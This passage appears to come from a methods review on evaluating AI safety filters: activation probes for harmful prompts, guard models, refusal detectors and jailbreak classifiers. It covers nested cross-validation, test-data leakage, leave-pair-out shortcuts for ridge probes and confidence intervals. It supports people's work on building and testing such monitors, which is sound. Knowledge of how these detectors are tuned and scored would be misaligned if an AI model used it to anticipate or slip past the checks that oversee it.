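In all four cases, the developer may also have to choose a layer, a penalty, the wording of a prompt or a threshold. Suppose a developer tries 40 combinations of layer and penalty and reports the highest cross-validated AUC. If every combination has a true AUC of 0.80 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest estimate will average about 0.865. In practice the errors are correlated, because every combination is tested on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest estimate will average about 0.83, which is still about 0.03 too high.

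The remedy is to repeat the search inside each training set. The developer splits the training set again, picks the combination with the best inner AUC, refits it on the whole training set and only then scores the held-out fold. The chosen layer may differ between folds. The resulting AUC measures the whole procedure, including the search. To build the final filter, the developer runs the same search on all the data. The number of inner fits is the number of outer folds times inner folds times combinations (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026).

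*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures the effect of skipping this step, though for models of brain recordings. The researchers trained probes at successive stages of six models, each with pretrained and with random weights, on three benchmarks. Across these 36 cases, choosing the stage by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine cases, the intermediate stage with the best test score seemed to beat the model's output, but the one with the best validation score fell more than 0.01 short of it. Part of the 0.034 arises because a noisy validation set sometimes leads to choosing a stage that really is worse, and a developer who can't see the test labels faces the same problem.

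*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no such inflation for probes on language models. On Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with a nested search. On GPT-2-Large, it was 0.761 and 0.788. However, the ordinary version used a fixed setting of eight dimensions, while the nested version searched ten settings. The comparison shows that the fixed setting was reasonable, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a developer reports the best of many settings. *RobustModelMaker* cites experiments in which the inflation grew with the number of settings searched and was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, the usual size for a new probe.

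Prompt wording also needs to be chosen on data separate from the test data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wrote four prompt templates for their language-model classifiers, chose the best one for each model on development data, and reported its AUC on separate test data. They also chose their probe design on the development data and kept it even though another design scored slightly higher on the test sets.

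The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but any detection rate reported with it does. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which studies probes in a model of protein structure, reports the best F1 over many thresholds on the held-out scores and rightly presents it as a measure of ranking. To estimate the detection rate of a working filter, the developer has to set the threshold using held-out scores from the inner folds and then count detections in the outer fold.

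### A probe with 30 harmful prompts

Suppose a team is building a probe for a new category of harm and wants to train the final version on all 300 prompts. This leaves no prompts for testing that version, so the team has to estimate the AUC of the training procedure instead. If a search for near-duplicates finds no related prompts, it is appropriate to assign prompts to folds individually.

Leave-pair-out requires 30 × 270 = 8,100 fits, one for each pair, and each fit trains on the remaining 29 harmful and 269 benign prompts. At 0.05 seconds per fit, the run takes under seven minutes. Leave-pair-out is the best choice when the team fixes the layer and penalty in advance. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this in their main experiments, taking the layer for one model from earlier work and using a standard penalty.

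Searching 40 combinations with five inner folds adds 200 inner fits to each outer fit. Leave-pair-out would then need 1.62 million inner fits, which would take nearly 23 hours. Paired ten-fold needs 100 outer fits and 20,000 inner ones, which take about 17 minutes. Each of its outer fits trains on 27 harmful prompts, compared with 29 for leave-pair-out, so its estimate is slightly more pessimistic.

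The team should keep all 270 benign prompts for training. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, using every negative example instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average when there were one to ten positive examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007.

For an AUC of 0.90 and roughly normal scores, DeLong's formula gives a standard error of about 0.029, so the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the harmful prompts. Adding 270 benign prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.028, while adding 30 harmful ones would reduce it to 0.021.

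DeLong's interval is probably too narrow for a probe with far more inputs than prompts, and the nested method of Bates and colleagues is safer. The nested method takes 3,000 fits with five folds and 200 partitions, if the developer reuses identical training sets. If every fit includes a search, the Nadeau and Bengio correction with 25 splits is more practical.

### Shortcuts for linear probes

For ridge regression, a single fit can replace all 8,100. Ridge regression fits the labels $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Its fitted scores are a matrix times the labels, $\hat y=Ay$. Let $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ be the residual of prompt $i$, and $a_{ij}$ the entries of $A$. Without prompt $i$ in training, its residual would be exactly

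$$\frac{e_i}{1-a_{ii}}.$$

Xu and Huang (2013), in *Asymptotic optimality and efficient computation of the leave-subject-out cross-validation*, extend this formula to leaving out a whole group, where a small matrix inverse replaces the division. For a harmful prompt $i$ and a benign prompt $j$, it reduces to

$$r_i=\frac{(1-a_{jj})e_i+a_{ij}e_j}{\Delta},\qquad r_j=\frac{(1-a_{ii})e_j+a_{ij}e_i}{\Delta},$$

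with $\Delta=(1-a_{ii})(1-a_{jj})-a_{ij}^2$. The held-out scores are $y_i-r_i$ and $y_j-r_j$.

Suppose the full fit gives the harmful prompt 0.8 and the benign one 0.4, with $a_{ii}=0.5$, $a_{jj}=0.4$ and $a_{ij}=0.1$. Then $\Delta=0.29$, and the held-out scores are 0.72 and 0.62. The harmful prompt still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10. The result is exact if the total penalty and the scaling of the activations stay the same in every fit. The group version applies in the same way to paired K-fold and to leaving out whole templates.

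Xu and Huang also give a faster approximation for large groups, which replaces the inverse of $I-A$ with $I+A$. For a single example, this multiplies the residual by 1.10 instead of 1.11 when $a_{ii}=0.1$, and by 1.5 instead of 2 when $a_{ii}=0.5$. Probes with more inputs than prompts often have large values of $a_{ii}$, so the exact formula is better for them, and for a pair it takes almost no computation.

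Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind. A common approximation starts from the model fitted to all the prompts and takes one step of Newton's method towards the model that would be fitted without the held-out prompts. A developer can check the approximation against a few dozen real refits before relying on it.

Any linear probe that penalises squared weights can be fitted much faster without changing its scores. The activations of 300 prompts span at most 300 dimensions, and the fitted weights always lie within that span. The developer can therefore rotate the activations once and describe each prompt by 300 coordinates instead of 4,096. This works as long as the individual fits do not rescale the original activations.

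*Excess Separability* (2026) chooses ridge regression over logistic regression because its fitted values are linear in the labels. With fixed folds, a developer can compute the matrix that maps labels to held-out scores once, then multiply it by any relabelling to get the new scores. The label-shuffling test for leaks therefore takes little extra computation. Shuffling labels within each fold also preserves the fold's class balance.

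### A fine-tuned guard model with 5,000 prompts

A guard model with several billion parameters may take hours to fit on expensive hardware, and the team usually wants to evaluate the specific model it will release. Both are reasons to use a single test set. With 5,000 prompts, the team could train on 3,500, validate on 500 and test on 1,000. If half the prompts are harmful, the scores are roughly normal and the AUC is 0.95, the standard error is about 0.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 plus or minus 0.012.

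Ten-fold cross-validation on all 5,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 0.003 at best, making the confidence interval half as wide as the one from a single held-out split. That is rarely worth fitting the model ten times, plus an eleventh for release, without ever testing the released model. DeLong's formula gives the interval for the held-out AUC, or Obuchowski's version does if some prompts share a template. In that case, all prompts from the same template belong on the same side of the split.

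If only 100 of the 5,000 prompts are harmful, a test set with a fifth of the data would contain 20 of them, and the interval would be plus or minus 0.044. Stratified five-fold cross-validation tests all 100 and could reduce this to about 0.02, which may justify fitting the classifier five times. The size of the smaller class is therefore a better guide to choosing a method than the total number of prompts.

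Spare fits are better used to train from different random starts. McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their fine-tuned models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, three times. Choosing among runs brings only a modest gain, at least for probes. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe design and compared the version with the lowest validation loss to the median version. Choosing by validation loss lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, with a median of 0.003. By comparison, the best design beat a simple linear probe by 0.039. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, so choosing by test score would have made the result look better than it was.

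### A refusal detector with five replies per prompt

The first decision matters most here. If the detector will score replies to new prompts, all five replies to a prompt have to be held out together. If the team will use the same 400 prompts as a fixed benchmark for new language models, all replies written by the same model have to be held out together instead.

For new prompts, grouped ten-fold cross-validation puts 40 prompts and their 200 replies in each fold. If 600 of the 2,000 replies are refusals, a single run compares about 84,000 of the 840,000 pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal. If pair-specific effects vary as much as in O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, the missing pairs would add a standard deviation of less than 0.001 to the AUC estimate, so paired K-fold is not worth its extra fits. Repeating grouped ten-fold five times takes 50 fits and averages out most of the remaining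 split noise.

Any inner search must also keep all replies to a prompt in the same fold, but this cannot correct the AUC estimate if the outer folds separate related replies. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), which examines preprocessing choices as a hidden form of tuning, found that nested cross-validation still gave overly optimistic estimates on data with related observations.

To compute the confidence interval, the developer resamples whole prompts within each fold. If results for replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 2,000 replies provide about as much information as 667 independent ones.

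### A jailbreak classifier from eight public datasets

A classifier trained on public datasets will face attacks from sources outside them, so the unit to hold out is the dataset. Datasets that share prompts or lists of seed requests count as one. Suppose three of eight datasets contain only attacks, two contain only benign prompts and three contain both. Leaving out one dataset at a time takes eight fits but gives an AUC only for each of the three mixed datasets. Paired K-fold with sources as folds takes 27 different fits and gives an AUC for all 30 combinations of an attack source and a benign source. For a fine-tuned model, eight fits may be all the developer can run. The developer can then report the AUC on the mixed datasets, the detection rate on the attack-only datasets and the false positive rate on the benign-only datasets.

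The search for a layer or penalty should also leave out whole datasets. If the inner folds mix the datasets, the search may select settings that help the classifier recognise a dataset. Under the scheme that needs less compute, each of the eight outer fits requires seven inner fits for each of 40 combinations, or 2,240 inner fits in total.

In Fomin's experiments, reading the activations at the last token before the model's reply, rather than at the end of the user's message, raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. A developer who picked the better position for each dataset after seeing these results would report an accuracy that no single classifier has. Fomin kept one layer and position throughout, although another layer had a slightly higher overall accuracy (82.3% against 81.8%).

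Eight sources are too few for a precise interval. If their results had a standard deviation of 0.08 and behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% range for a ninth source would be the average plus or minus 0.20. The sources also share training data, so even this range is rough. Listing the result for every source is more useful than a narrow interval computed from thousands of prompts.

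### How recent probe papers choose

Most recent probe papers use cross-validation to choose settings and a separate test set to report the AUC. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the most explicit rule for choosing settings. They trained probes on 113 datasets and chose among ten settings for each type of probe, using a selection method that depended on the number of training examples.

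| Training examples | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Highest AUC on the training data |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

The reported AUCs come from separate test sets with 1,945 examples on average. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of test information because they used test AUCs to choose some general settings for their probes on sparse autoencoder features.

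The rule is based on the total number of examples, so it suits balanced data better than the probe's data, which has 30 harmful prompts. Under the rule, 300 examples would get a single split, with six harmful prompts in the validation set. At an AUC of 0.90, the standard error would be about 0.064, which is far too large for choosing among 40 combinations. Repeated stratified folds inside the training data would make better use of the few harmful prompts.

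Other papers use five-fold cross-validation to choose settings such as the layer. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of 80 this way, though a later run put layer 30 slightly ahead, so neighbouring layers were nearly tied. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses grouped five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer, penalty and method of combining tokens, and reports the cross-validated AUC beside the AUC on 152 held-out samples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also choose the layer by cross-validated AUC, and base their conclusions on datasets of a different kind from the training data.

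Test data still sometimes leaks into layer selection. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) selects the layer with the highest validation AUC, but only from layers whose results were already significant on test data. The effect is probably small if most layers passed, but a stricter procedure would not have used test data to choose the layer.

### What to report

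A report that says only "ten-fold cross-validation, AUC 0.91" doesn't give readers enough to recompute the number, which could be a within-fold, paired or pooled AUC. It should state which of these it uses, the number of folds and repetitions, and the order of averaging if it matters. It should also give the number of examples of each class in every group and source, and explain how the developer defined the groups and searched for near-duplicates. Finally, it should list every setting the developer tried, including abandoned ones, and identify the data used to choose among them.

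Fomin is a good model for the technical part. It names the software function, the number of folds, the random seed, the penalty and the class weights, and it releases the code. But the same seed may produce different folds in another version of the software, so it is safer to publish the fold assignments themselves.

The most useful addition is a file of held-out scores, with one row for each time a classifier scored an example. Each row needs the score, the example's identifier, label, group and source, the repetition, and the fit, so that readers can tell which scores came from the same classifier. Anyone can then recompute the AUC, try another interval or check a single source. The file is small. For the probe with 300 prompts, it has 3,000 rows with paired ten-fold and 16,200 with leave-pair-out. It doesn't need to contain the prompts, so a team can publish it even when the prompts are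 too dangerous to release.

A report that gives an interval for a filter's AUC should state how the interval was computed and what quantity it is meant to cover. McKenzie and colleagues give error bars for fine-tuned models that show the spread over three training runs, and give none for prompted models because those return the same scores on every run. But the AUC of a deterministic filter still depends on which prompts are in the test set. A report should also state whether the developer retrained the filter on all the data after the evaluation.
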